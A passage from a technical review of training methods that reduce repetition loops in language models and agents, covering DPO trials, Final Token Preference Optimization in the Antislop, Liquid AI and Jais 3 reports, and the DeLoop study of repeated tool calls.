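The reported 2% of 25 cases would be half a case. Wang, Zou and Min may have run each case several times, but they don't mention doing so. The reported 45% of 28 cases isn't a whole number either. These discrepancies hardly affect the main result, because a drop from about 15 loops to one, or from about 12 to none, is very unlikely to be chance. The evidence for business rules is weaker. The paper reports a probability below 0.001 for all three failures, but the correct value for business rules is 0.002 or 0.11, depending on which earlier run is used for comparison.

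These percentages cannot be compared directly with those for beam search. DPO was tested on the kinds of cases where the model often looped. The beam-search figures count whole batches, and most calls in those batches would not have looped anyway. Twenty clean batches contain several thousand calls, so beam search passed a larger test, though repeated runs of similar transactions are not independent.

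The number of copies in the rejected answers also seemed to matter:

| Copies in the rejected answers | Business rules | Method calls | Diagram code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 8% | 6% |
| 4 | 2% | 4% | 3% |
| 8, 16 or a mixture | 0% | 2% | 0% |

Across all 83 cases, this is about five loops after training with two copies and at most one after training with eight. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five, so the table gives only weak support for training with long loops.

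If long loops do work better, part of the reason may be a false end marker (EOS) that LLaMA-Factory's template may have added to the rejected answers. For a 40-token sentence, the marker would cancel nearly all of the push against a two-copy loop but only a small part of the push against a 16-copy loop. Removing the marker and repeating the comparison would test this explanation.

### Is it a universal solution?

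Wang, Zou and Min's results support a much narrower claim than their description of DPO as a "universal model-level solution". They tested the trained model on the three kinds of failure it was trained to avoid, and report no results on other kinds or on a different task. They don't state whether they also used any of the test cases to make training pairs. They expect that the model may need periodic retraining as new failures appear, which a universal solution would not require.

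It's unclear whether a single model avoided all three loops. The paper lists a separate training time for each failure, which suggests three training runs. If each run produced its own model, the company would need to switch between models or train one on all the pairs, and that one might do worse on some of the failures.

The paper also gives no quality score after DPO, which is a serious gap for business rules, where the training pair favours a much shorter answer. A model that always stopped after seven steps would have a loop rate of zero but might leave out rules that a bank's developers need to know. Human judgments like those the team used for the presence penalty would have shown whether this happened. The team writes that processing times returned to normal after DPO but gives no times.

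DPO is "model-level" in that it changes the weights, but that doesn't necessarily remove the underlying tendency to repeat. To test this, the team could have given both models text that repeated a passage more and more times and measured whether the probability of another repeat still rose. Like the studies of mined pairs, this one lacks a control model trained only on the chosen answers.

The study shows that DPO on artificial loops can make a known failure much rarer, even when the model had looped in about half the test cases. This is useful when a decoding setting fails, as the presence penalty did for method calls and diagrams. For business rules, the penalty matched DPO's result of 0 loops in 30 cases, needed no training, and had a known effect on quality.

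Ordinary code could also have fixed part of the problem. A program can remove duplicate lines from a list that should contain each call once, and it can count the `if` lines in a diagram to find where the surplus `endif` lines begin. Combined with a check that stops generation after a few repeats, such code would probably save most of the time lost on diagrams. It would work less well for method calls, because the model sometimes left the loop and listed more correct calls, which an early stop would cut off.

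## Training only the token at which a loop begins

Sunline's cleanest training pairs let DPO act directly on the choice between repeating a line and moving on. Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) trains only that choice. A training example is an unfinished text that stops just before the loop, one token that would start the loop, and several alternative tokens that would each continue the text differently. The developer doesn't need a good answer to the prompt, or even a complete one.

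### From stock phrases to loops

*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) introduced FTPO to reduce a different kind of repetition, the words and phrases that a model overuses across texts. In stories by gemma-3-12b, the name "Elara" appeared about 85,000 times as often as in human writing. DRY and similar penalties cannot prevent this because they compare passages only within a single text.

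The first remedy, the Antislop Sampler, checks the text for banned phrases during decoding. When it finds one, it goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and samples again. In tests on gemma-3-12b, it removed all the banned phrases without making the writing worse, but it cut generation speed by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96% with 8,000.

Each time the sampler goes back, it also produces a training example. If a story has reached "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token is "Elara" and the chosen tokens might be "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". A model trained on such examples can run at full speed without the sampler.

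A loop begins at the token where the model starts to copy what it has just written. Liquid AI used DPO on whole answers in January 2026 and soon added a stage that targets this token. The company's May post, *LFM2.5-8B-A1B*, describes shifting probability from loop-triggering tokens to plausible alternatives in a model with 8 billion parameters. During reinforcement learning, the company also discouraged the model from overusing restart words such as "Wait". The post gives no loop rates. In July, *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, by Paech and colleagues at Liquid AI, presented a full recipe called *Antidoom* and its first results.

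Two families of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence adopted FTPO in November. The K2 Team added a brief FTPO stage for its models with 3.7 and 7 billion parameters, because extensive training on long tasks makes small models prone to loops (*K2-Horizon*, 2026). The Jais Team then adapted all six K2-Horizon models to Arabic and applied FTPO to each. Its report, *Jais 3* (2026), has the most detailed account of the method and by far the largest test.

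### Finding the token

After SFT, each Jais model generated its own training data, so it had produced every token it learned to reject. The prompts came from a collection that Liquid AI published for this purpose, with 474,229 questions from 14 public datasets of mathematics, code, chat and general knowledge. To provoke loops, the team sampled at temperatures of 0.1 to 0.4. Each completion could run to 8,192 tokens, and the program recorded the 20 most probable tokens at every position.

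The Antidoom detector then searches the text for loops by taking a 16-character sample every 128 characters and looking for the same 16 characters nearby. The distance between the two is a possible length of the repeated unit, from 1 to 1,024 characters. The detector reports a loop if this unit occurs at least four times in a row and the copies together cover at least 60 characters.

This rule needs much less text to detect a loop than the 30-gram rule of Pipis and colleagues. A repeated 40-character sentence can count as a loop after 160 characters. However, the rule has a greater risk of false alarms. For example, it counts a row of 60 hyphens in a plain-text table as a loop. It also misses loops of paragraphs longer than 1,024 characters.

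The rejected token is the first token of the first repeat. Suppose a model writes "Wait, let me check the sum again." and then starts the same sentence again. The training context ends after the first sentence, and the second "Wait" is the rejected token. If the repeat starts with a space or a punctuation mark, the program moves on to the next token.

The program takes the chosen tokens from the 20 it recorded at this position. It removes the rejected token and its variants in upper or lower case, applies the sampling temperature to the rest, and keeps those with at least 1% of the probability of the strongest one left. The rule is stricter at low temperatures. If the recorded probabilities are those at temperature 1, a token needs at least 63% of the strongest alternative's recorded probability when the sampling temperature is 0.1, and 16% when it is 0.4. This keeps out nonsense, because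 the remaining tokens were already plausible under the model. But if the model loops because it can't produce the next step of a proof, the token that begins this step may not be among them.

When a model loops after it has finished its answer, the best alternative is EOS. Liquid AI's version of the recipe filters out short tokens and tokens without letters or digits, which could also remove EOS. Anyone using FTPO to fix missing endings should check that EOS appears among the chosen tokens.

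A few tokens open a large share of the loops. Liquid AI counted them in about 20,000 examples from an early version of its LFM2.5-2.6B model:

| First token of the repeat | Share of loops |
|---|---|
| the | 11.4% |
| So | 4.5% |
| Alternatively | 3.2% |
| Wait | 2.6% |
| But | 2.5% |

Liquid AI considers these tokens overtrained, meaning that the model falls back on them when it is uncertain. The counts alone are weak evidence for this, since "the" is the most common word in English and would open many loops anyway. But the counts matter for training, because if most examples reject the same few tokens, the model learns to avoid them everywhere, even where "Wait" would introduce a useful check. Liquid AI warns that this makes reasoning worse.

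The Jais team therefore sampled examples with common openers less often, using the weight

$$\left(\frac{m}{\text{count}}\right)^{0.3}$$

where $m$ is the median count of the rejected tokens. An opener that is 100 times as common as the median gets a weight of 0.25, so it ends up about 25 times as common in the training data. The team also removed the most frequent chosen tokens from some examples, which makes it less likely that one overused word simply replaces another.

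Finally, the team dropped examples whose context was longer than 6,000 tokens, or 4,096 for the 32-billion-parameter model, which left between 10,530 and 11,486 examples per model. Training therefore excluded loops that begin late in a long reasoning trace.

### The loss at one position

Let $z_r$ be the logit of the rejected token, $z_c$ that of a chosen token, and $\Delta_c = z_c - z_r$ the chosen token's lead. If $C$ is the set of chosen tokens, the first part of the loss in *Jais 3* is

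$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} w_c \,\ln\bigl(1 + e^{\,\varepsilon - \Delta_c}\bigr)$$

with $\varepsilon = 2$. The weight $w_c$ is $(\varepsilon - \Delta_c)/\varepsilon$, limited to the range from 0 to 1. For a single chosen token, this gives the following values:

| Lead of the chosen token | Odds, chosen to rejected | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.37 to 1 | 1 | 3.05 |
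| 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 | 2.13 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.66 |
| 2 or more | 7.4 to 1 or higher | 0 | 0 |

A chosen token stops contributing to training once it is 7.4 times as probable as the token that opens the loop. DPO has no such cut-off. If DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ moves the chosen token's log-probability lead from −1 to 2 on the same example, the push still has 85% of its initial strength, so training keeps driving the two tokens apart.

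The original loss of Paech and colleagues divides by the sum of the weights, while the Jais version divides by the number of chosen tokens. Suppose an example has four chosen tokens, of which three already lead the rejected token by 2 and the fourth trails it by 1. The original loss is 3.05, and the Jais loss is a quarter of that, 0.76. The Jais loss therefore shrinks as more alternatives overtake the rejected token. That is probably better for loops, where one good alternative is enough, whereas a model that overuses "Elara" needs a variety of names.

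The second part of the loss keeps the model close to where it started. If $d_v$ is the change in the logit of token $v$ since SFT, $T$ the set of chosen and rejected tokens and $N$ the rest of the vocabulary, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tether}} = \frac{0.4}{|N|}\sum_{v \in N} d_v^2 \;+\; \frac{0.05}{|T|}\sum_{v \in T} \max\bigl(|d_v| - 0.5,\; 0\bigr)^2$$

The logits of the tokens in $T$ can move by 0.5 without adding to the loss, and moving them further adds little. With three chosen tokens, lowering the rejected token's logit by 3 adds only 0.08. Moving every logit in the rest of the vocabulary by 0.5 adds 0.1.

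But the first term is an average over about 250,000 tokens in most of the Jais models. If one of them moves by 3, the loss rises by only about 0.00001. The tether therefore prevents general drift but hardly restrains a large change in a single token outside the list, which might be EOS. To notice such a change, a developer has to measure, before and after training, how often completions end properly.

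Liquid AI lists the use of logits among FTPO's differences from DPO. A penalty on probabilities would put pressure on unrelated tokens, because changing one token's probability shifts the others. But when a pair differs in a single token, DPO doesn't put direct pressure on unrelated logits either, so on such pairs FTPO differs from DPO in its use of several alternatives, the cut-off and the tether. Unlike DPO on whole answers, FTPO also doesn't train on the text before the loop.

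FTPO also avoids several of DPO's practical problems. Since the chosen and rejected continuations are each one token long, the model can't lower the loss by writing shorter answers. A rejected loop can't end with a false EOS, and no judge has to check whether a chosen answer is correct.

FTPO teaches the model not to begin a second copy of a passage, but it never trains on positions deep inside a loop. Its loss therefore doesn't directly make it easier for the model to leave a loop it has already entered. DPO with long rejected loops does train on those positions.

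### Stopping before the model breaks

The Jais team trained adapters for at most one pass through the examples, with a learning rate of $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$. Liquid AI found that rates from $4 \times 10^{-6}$ to $2 \times 10^{-5}$ worked best. Both teams stopped training when *chosen-win*, the share of chosen tokens that have become more probable than the rejected token, reached 0.35.

This can be enough to avoid loops, even though almost two thirds of the alternatives are still less likely than the token that opens the loop, because only one alternative per example has to become more likely than that token. If every example has three chosen tokens and exactly one of them is more likely than the rejected token, chosen-win is 0.33, and greedy decoding avoids the loop in every example.

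Liquid AI reports that stopping training at 0.35 typically cut loop rates from 20–30% to 1–2% with little damage to the model. Longer training tended to degrade the model and often created new loops.

An experiment in *Antislop* shows that training on single tokens can go badly. Paech and colleagues trained gemma-3-12b on 10,000 examples until the chosen tokens were more probable than the rejected ones 95% of the time, and varied the safeguards in the loss. A language model graded the writing out of 100.

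| Version of FTPO | Banned phrases removed | Writing score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0% | 67.8 |
| Standard settings | 84.5% | 67.9 |
| Cut-off at a lead of 16 instead of 2 | 98.2% | 19.6 |
| No tether on chosen and rejected tokens | 94.5% | 39.7 |
| Tether on them eight times as strong | 55.9% | 69.7 |

Without an effective cut-off, training against repetition left the model repeating single words, the worst kind of loop, even though it avoided the banned phrases almost perfectly. A developer who counted only banned phrases would have picked this version as the best. A loop detector that doesn't recognise the new failure could mislead a developer in the same way.

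### Results from 0.9 to 375 billion parameters

On hard mathematics and coding prompts, the early version of LFM2.5-2.6B looped in 10.2% of completions before Antidoom and in 1.4% afterwards. Liquid AI also applied Antidoom to Qwen3.5-4B, an open model from Alibaba, and its loop rate under greedy decoding fell from 22.9% to 1%. For LFM2.5-2.6B, generating the examples took about an hour on eight GPUs, and training took one to two hours on one GPU.

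These figures may not apply to the released LFM2.5-2.6B. Liquid AI's August post about that model, *LFM2.5-2.6B*, describes supervised fine-tuning, specialised teacher models, distillation and reinforcement learning, but no Antidoom stage.

The Jais team tested each model on 3,061 prompts from the same public sources as the training prompts, with no overlap. Each model answered every prompt at temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 with up to 22,000 tokens, which gives 9,183 completions per version. The table shows the share of completions in which the Antidoom detector found a loop. Unlike the 32-billion-parameter model, the 36-billion and 375-billion models are *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only a small part of their weights for each token.

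| Parameters | Before SFT | After SFT | After FTPO | After reinforcement learning | Reduction by FTPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 16.5% | 31.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 26-fold |
| 3.7 billion | 9.1% | 15.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 17-fold |
| 7 billion | 10.3% | 14.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% | 10-fold |
| 32 billion | 4.0% | 6.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 17-fold |
| 36 billion | 5.5% | 9.9% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 7-fold |
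| 375 billion | 3.9% | 5.4% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 3-fold |
| Average | 8.2% | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 13-fold |

With this many completions, chance cannot explain any of FTPO's reductions. Even for the largest model, loops fell from about 500 to about 170. These results are also much firmer than those of the DPO trials, most of which tested a few dozen to a few hundred cases.

SFT made all six models loop more, as it did with some of the page-transcription models. The 3.7-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models had already been through FTPO once, as part of K2-Horizon, but still looped in about one completion in ten after the first stage of Arabic training.

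Reinforcement learning came last and rewarded correct answers in mathematics, code, instruction following and Arabic grammar. Loops became rarer still, even though the models also became more certain of their tokens, which usually makes loops more likely. A likely reason for the drop is that a looping answer never earns the reward. Since every model went through FTPO first, the results don't show how many loops reinforcement learning would have removed by itself.

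### Why low temperatures became safe

Before FTPO, loops were most common at low temperatures, as usual. The 7-billion-parameter Jais model looped in 18.8% of completions at temperature 0.1 and 7.7% at 0.6. After FTPO, its rate was between 1.1% and 1.9% at all three temperatures and rose slightly with temperature. *Jais 3* reports the same reversal for all six models. At temperature 0.1, their loop rates ranged from 7.0% to 37.5% before FTPO and from 0.1% to 1.6% after.

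The reversal follows from how temperature works. Suppose the token that opens a loop has a logit 0.5 higher than the best alternative. The odds in its favour are 148 to 1 at temperature 0.1 but only 2.3 to 1 at 0.6, so the alternative has a much better chance at the higher temperature. If training gives the alternative the 0.5 lead instead, the same odds favour the alternative, and the loop rarely starts at the low temperature but sometimes does at the higher one.

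Benchmark scores shifted in the same way. Before Antidoom, LFM2.5-2.6B scored higher as the temperature rose and loops became rarer. Afterwards, its scores were higher overall but dropped at temperature 1.0, and near-greedy decoding worked best. Qwen3.5-4B showed the same pattern. Liquid AI concludes that loops may be a large part of the reason reasoning models are commonly run at high temperatures. Two models are not enough to settle this, and the Jais team still recommends temperatures of 0.7 for Arabic and 1.0 for English.

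Liquid AI attributes the higher scores entirely to the reduction in loops, since the training examples teach nothing about mathematics or code. This explanation is reasonable and would be easy to test by comparing the two versions of the model only on questions where neither looped. If those scores also differed, FTPO must have affected more than loops.

FTPO raised the 7-billion-parameter Jais model's average score on Arabic benchmarks by about two points. Removing loops could plausibly explain this gain. At temperature 0.6, the share of completions that looped on the test prompts fell by about 6 percentage points. If looping fell by a similar amount on the benchmark questions, one in three of the answers that no longer looped would have to be correct to raise the score by two points.

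### Loops that remain, and loops that nobody counts

One round of training doesn't cover every loop, because once the model stops starting loops with one token, it reaches new contexts where other tokens may start them. Liquid AI therefore suggests repeating the procedure with fresh examples from the model's latest version.

Later rounds need far more computation because loops have become rare. If each looping completion yields one example, a model that loops 14% of the time needs about 130,000 completions to produce 18,000 examples, the minimum the Jais team collected for its smaller models. At a loop rate of 1.2%, it needs 1.5 million. A developer can accept a smaller set or choose prompts on which the model still loops, though choosing prompts this way makes the examples less varied.

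The largest Jais model improved least. Its loop rate after FTPO was the highest of the six, although it had looped least before. Size alone may not explain this, because the 32-billion-parameter model, nearly the same size as the 36-billion one, improved 17-fold. In both mixture-of-experts models, the team's adapters left the *routed experts* frozen. These are the parts that only some tokens pass through, and they contain most of the weights. The two mixture-of-experts models improved 3-fold and 7-fold, while the four ordinary models improved at least 10-fold. The adapters plausibly had less influence on the mixture-of-experts models, but the team did not test this by training the experts as well.

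The team also used the same settings for models of all sizes, but large models may need different ones. Paech and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B was prone to repetition and other damage during FTPO. They had to train only its final layer, and the model then suppressed only 66% of the banned phrases, compared with 89% for the smaller Mistral model.

A more general weakness of the Jais results is that the same detector selected the training examples and scored the trained models. It recognises only exact copies. A model that has learned not to start a sentence the same way twice might repeat the same idea in new words, and the measured loop rate would fall even though the reasoning was still repetitive. Like other exact-copy detectors, this one also misses lists whose numbers change in every copy and text that runs on without repeating.

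One could fairly easily check how common these cases are by comparing the share of completions that reach the 22,000-token limit before and after FTPO. This would reveal most of them, and a second detector that compares meanings could find some of the rest. The higher benchmark scores suggest that many former loops became finished answers. But the scores are averages over all questions, so some loops may only have changed their wording.

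### FTPO and DPO on the same examples

Paech and colleagues trained gemma-3-12b with DPO and FTPO on the same examples, but DPO could use only one of the chosen tokens in each example, while FTPO used all of them. The long stories in the table ran to about 30,000 tokens. Language models graded both kinds of writing. The diversity score compares how varied the vocabulary is with that of the untrained model.

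| Training | Banned phrases removed | Writing score | Long stories | Diversity | School arithmetic (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 | 88.8% |
| FTPO, 2,000 phrases | 92.4% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 | 87.6% |
| DPO, 2,000 phrases | 82.0% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 | 84.7% |
| FTPO, 8,000 phrases | 83.4% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 | 88.9% |
| DPO, 8,000 phrases | 81.4% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 | 86.4% |

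With 8,000 phrases, the two methods removed almost the same share, so they differ mainly in how much damage they did. DPO halved the score for long stories, which are especially sensitive to repetition.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to DPO, because the team trained both methods until chosen tokens won 85% of the time. A separate test found that DPO's writing quality fell sharply once that rate passed 40%, while FTPO could be trained to nearly 100%. A developer using DPO would stop earlier or choose a larger $\beta$. Paech and colleagues tried a larger $\beta$ on a list of 1,000 phrases. With $\beta = 1.0$ instead of 0.1, DPO lowered quality by less than 1%, but it removed only 74.7% of the phrases, compared with 94.4% for FTPO. In this test, which FTPO's inventors ran themselves, FTPO still did better than the gentler DPO.

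These results provide little evidence about DPO as it is usually applied to loops. Both methods trained on single tokens, so the experiment compares their losses, not single-token training with whole-answer training. The experiment also targeted stock phrases, which a model can replace with a synonym, whereas a model that leaves a loop has to find a way to continue its reasoning.

Neither Liquid AI nor the Jais team trained a DPO model on the same loops for comparison. Liquid AI's January run with DPO reduced loops about 3.5-fold, and its Antidoom run on LFM2.5-2.6B reduced them about 7-fold, but the two runs used different models, so the gap may have little to do with the loss. A fair test would collect one set of loops from one SFT model, then train one copy of the model with DPO on those loops and complete good answers, and another with FTPO on the tokens that begin the loops. Both copies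 would then answer the same new prompts. Accuracy would matter as much as the loop rate, because only the complete answers could teach the model a step it was missing.

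## Whether the gains hold on new tasks, settings and later training

A model that no longer loops in a test may start again when users give it other tasks, when someone compresses its weights, or when its developer trains it further. The trials against loops cover these changes unevenly:

| Change | Who tested it | Who did not |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts of the same kind | *Jais 3*, Cardoso and colleagues, *DeLoop* | Unclear for Kutalev and Markoff and for *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* |
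| New tasks | *DeLoop* | *Jais 3*, Cardoso and colleagues, *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* |
| Longer outputs | *Jais 3*; *DeLoop*, by number of steps | Cardoso and colleagues |
| Other temperatures | *Jais 3*, Liquid AI | Cardoso and colleagues; *DeLoop*, except for single steps |
| Compressed context | *DeLoop* | All the others |
| Quantised weights | Cardoso and colleagues, who saw loops return in one four-bit model | *DeLoop*, Liquid AI |
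| Further training | *Jais 3* (reinforcement learning), *DeLoop* (supervised fine-tuning) | Cardoso and colleagues, *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* |

New prompts of the same kind are the easiest of these tests. *Jais 3* provides stronger evidence, from longer outputs. After FTPO, the models rarely looped even though the test allowed completions far longer than any training context, so loops late in the output can't have been common.

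Only *DeLoop* measured loops on tasks that had supplied no training pairs, and it did so for a different kind of loop.

### Agents that repeat a tool call

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps. At each step it calls a tool, such as a search or a command, and reads the result, called the *observation*, before choosing the next call. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues, most of them at Google, studied agents that repeat a call and get the same observation. Each call is short and ends normally, so a detector that looks for consecutive copies of text can miss the failure.

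Let $a_t$ be the call at step $t$ and $o_t$ its observation. A function $\kappa$ removes differences in spacing and in the order of a call's arguments. The signature of a step is $x_t = (\kappa(a_t), o_t)$. The value

$$s_t = \mathbf{1}\bigl[x_t \in \{x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}\}\bigr]$$

is 1 when the run already contains the same signature and 0 when it doesn't. A step with the value 1 is a *looping action*, and a run counts as looping if it contains at least one. A single wasted call is therefore enough, which makes these loop rates much higher than they would be under a rule that requires several copies. A repeated call that returns something new doesn't count, because checking again can be sensible.

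In one run, the agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It called `FindUnvisitedOnlineServer(start_row=3, start_col=0)` and got the server at row 3, column 0. It made the same call twice more and got the same server, since it had never marked that server as visited. Later it did call `MarkVisited(row=3, col=0)`. The training pair rejects the repeated search and chooses the later marking, with the history just before the repeated search as the prompt for both. In general, the chosen action is the one at step

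$$t' = \min\{u > t : s_u = 0,\; \kappa(a_u) \neq \kappa(a_t)\}$$

which is the first later action that neither loops nor makes the same call. If the agent never leaves the loop, there is no pair. The rule needs no answer key and no judge, and 82.6% of the pairs came from runs that failed.

The weakness of these preference pairs is that the chosen action comes from later in the task than the rejected one, when the agent may have known more. One pair rejects a repeated search for land and chooses `Done(answer=1)`, which ends the task. If the agent still had work to do when it repeated the search, this pair trains it to guess the answer.

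The main tests used CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves with tool calls. Whenever the history exceeded 4,096 tokens, the program replaced the older steps with the model's own summary. For Qwen3-8B, this compression raised the share of runs with a loop from 29.0% to 57.3%. One reason is that compression removes the record of earlier calls. In 300 reconstructed histories, the model repeated its most recent call in 3.3% of samples when the history showed that call and in 48.8% when the team had deleted it. But in a quarter of the compressed runs, the agent repeated a call that still appeared word for word in its context, so better summaries would not remove all the loops.

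### What the training achieved

The team trained each model on pairs from its own runs and tested it on 300 new CodeGym tasks with greedy decoding. They trained Qwen3-8B for one pass over 8,000 pairs with $\beta = 0.05$.

| Model | Runs with a loop, before → after | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 |
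| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.5 → 8.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% → 26.0% | 49.7% → 55.3% | 19.2 → 15.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.8% → 19.4% | 17.5 → 5.7 |

Chance cannot explain the drop in loops, but the gains in solved tasks are less certain. With 300 tasks, two independent sets of results would differ by 7 points through chance about 8% of the time. Still, three models gained between 5.6 and 7.2 points, and these gains are unlikely to all be luck.

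*DeLoop* also includes the controls that the page-transcription and banking trials lacked. Most of these controls used the same model and 8,000 examples. The GRPO row refers to an online reinforcement learning method in which the model generates a group of outputs and training makes those with above-average reward more probable.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
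| None | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| SFT on runs that solved the task | 42.7% | 21.3% |
| SFT on the chosen actions alone | 37.7% | 21.3% |
| DPO, with random steps from failed runs rejected | 34.7% | 25.7% |
| DPO, with looping actions rejected and task outcomes used to build the pairs | 22.3% | 25.7% |
| GRPO, with a penalty for each looping action | 15.0% | 24.7% |
| DPO on the loop pairs described above | 6.1% | 25.9% |

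Training on good actions alone removed some loops, but adding rejected actions removed far more. The chosen actions mattered too. When the team replaced each one with a random action from the same history, 41.9% of runs still looped. After about 500 updates on pairs of two random actions, the agent looped slightly more often than the untrained one.

Adding a likelihood term on the chosen action, the common fix for displacement, raised the share of runs that looped from 6.1% to 27.0%. Plain DPO lowered the average log-probability of the looping action from −40.6 to −132.6, and that of the chosen action from −44.0 to −51.1. With the likelihood term, the chosen action rose to −3.1, but the looping action also rose, to −28.7. The term was averaged over tokens and had a weight of 1. For a 20-token action, it adds 0.05 to an upward push on the chosen action that starts at 0.025 under DPO, so it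 dominates the training. A much smaller weight might do less harm.

### Refusing to run the repeated call

The team also built a blocker that returns the earlier result with a warning instead of running a repeated call again. With the blocker, a looping call ran in 5.7% of tasks, about the same as after DPO. But in 71.3% of tasks, Qwen3-8B still proposed a call it had already made, compared with 69.8% without the blocker and 13.6% after DPO.

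The blocker stops looping calls from running, but the model keeps attempting them. Even an explicit warning in the context hardly changed what it tried to do next. The model wrote out every refused call in full and used 24,900 tokens per task, slightly more than without the blocker, while DPO cut this to 12,700. A blocker is enough to protect a database or a paid service from duplicate requests, but it doesn't save the model's computation. With both the blocker and DPO, a looping call ran in only 1.3% of tasks.

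Ordinary decoding settings didn't help against these loops. The agent looped in 63.3% of runs at temperature 0.7 and in 65.7% with a repetition penalty of 1.2. Yet it solved 29.3% and 29.0% of the tasks with these settings, more than the 25.9% after DPO. These differences may be noise, because each decoding setting was tested in one run, while the DPO figure is an average of three. Still, an agent that loops less doesn't necessarily solve more tasks.

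### A right answer, or a shorter wrong one?

Before training, 85% of Qwen3-8B's looping runs failed, compared with 68% of its other runs. If the runs that stopped looping had then succeeded as often as the others, the share of solved tasks would have risen by about 9 points, but it rose by only 0.8. For Qwen3-14B, the same calculation gives an expected gain of 7 points, and the actual gain was 7.2. This close match may be partly luck, since loops are also more common on tasks that the agent would have failed anyway. But both results would make sense if the larger model can often finish a task once it stops looping and the smaller one usually can't.

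The smaller model ends the task instead. The team took 250 points at which the untrained agent had looped and let each model choose one action greedily. DPO lowered the share of looping actions from 15.6% to 6.0%, but the share of recorded chosen actions hardly changed (20.8% to 19.2%). Calls to `Done()` rose from 3.6% to 24.0%. This looks like displacement, because the chosen and looping actions both lost probability while a third option gained it.

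Ending early caused no measured loss of accuracy for Qwen3-8B, however. On 164 of the 300 tasks, the trained agent answered within four steps on average. Both agents solved 30.1% of their attempts at these tasks, but the trained agent took 2.7 steps and the untrained agent took 13.0. The 95% interval for the difference in solve rate runs from −6.3 to +6.1 points, so a moderate loss is possible. On these tasks, training mostly made the agent reach wrong answers sooner, which saves computing time but doesn't help a user who needs the right answer.

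There is also a mathematical reason to report the number of steps with every loop rate. Suppose that, given what the agent can see after compression, each action it takes has at least a probability $\delta$ of being a repeat. If the agent makes on average at most $\varepsilon$ looping actions per task, then the expected number $W$ of actions after the first compression satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[W] \leq \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

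With $\delta = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the agent can take at most 2.5 such actions. It can loop less without doing less work only if it gets better at telling repeats from new actions. Over-training instead made the agent do less work. When the team raised the learning rate from $8 \times 10^{-6}$ to $3 \times 10^{-5}$, loops fell to 0.7% of runs, but the agent stopped after 1.6 steps on average and solved only 19.3% of the tasks.

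With the standard settings, shorter runs explain only part of the improvement. The share of looping actions fell from 22.3% to 4.1% in steps 6 to 10 of a run. In steps 16 to 20 it fell from 42.8% to 25.7%, a much smaller relative drop, although the few runs that last that long may be the hardest ones. Slightly altered calls also fell, from 34.3% to 19.0% of the agent's actions, so the agent didn't switch to them instead of looping.

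Training removed some useful checks along with the loops. When an earlier call had since returned a different result, making it reasonable to try again, the untrained model repeated the call in 51.7% of samples and the trained model in 36.1%.

### Other contexts and other tasks

The trained agent still looped much less than the untrained one when the team changed only how much history the agent could see. The team trained Qwen3-8B on runs with summaries at 4,096 tokens, then tested it with the full history, with summaries at 8,192 and 2,048 tokens, and with a history that simply dropped old steps. The trained agent looped in 4.7% to 12.8% of runs, compared with 29.0% to 65.3% for the untrained one.

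The team mostly used a second version of Qwen3-8B for tests on other tasks. Its training included 4,635 additional pairs from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, from the same game in another agent program called Open-AgentRL, and from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. This version also had lower loop rates under seven other ways of storing the history, at 6% to 21% instead of 43% to 63%.

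| Test | Training pairs from the same source? | Loop rate, before → after | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Yes, from other games | 55.2% → 27.6% | 37.3% → 38.1% |
| Open-AgentRL | Yes, from other games | 79.0% → 73.5% | 43.9% → 45.5% |
| AppWorld, tasks in simulated apps | No | 73.7% → 40.9% | 7.0% → 5.8% |
| ScienceWorld, simulated experiments | No | 96.5% → 83.5% | 3.5% → 1.5% |
| BrowseComp-Plus, web research | No | 22.4% → 1.2% | About the same |

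The benefit clearly varies a lot between environments, although the rows are not strictly comparable because each environment has its own rule for detecting loops. Loops nearly vanished in web research, while five out of six runs in ScienceWorld still looped. Using training pairs from the same source did not guarantee a benefit either, as Open-AgentRL shows. In AppWorld and ScienceWorld, where the model seldom succeeded before training, it succeeded slightly less often afterward.

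Training on CodeGym pairs alone also reduced repetition somewhat on other tasks. It lowered Qwen3-8B's loop rate in web research to 6.4% and its useless duplicate calls on Terminal-Bench from 16.6 to 6.9 per task. For Qwen3-32B, trained the same way, the share of ALFWorld runs with loops fell from 64.9% to 54.5%, and the success rate rose from 33.6% to 42.5%.

Transfer failed in the other direction. Qwen3-8B trained only on pairs from the other environments still looped in 55.3% of CodeGym runs, compared with 57.3% before training. Yet it solved 31.3% of the tasks, up from 25.1% before training and more than any version trained on CodeGym pairs, including the one trained on both kinds (30.3%). If these gains are real, they can't come mainly from removing loops, because the model with the highest success looped almost as much as before. The pairs from the other environments probably taught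 it something else about using tools.

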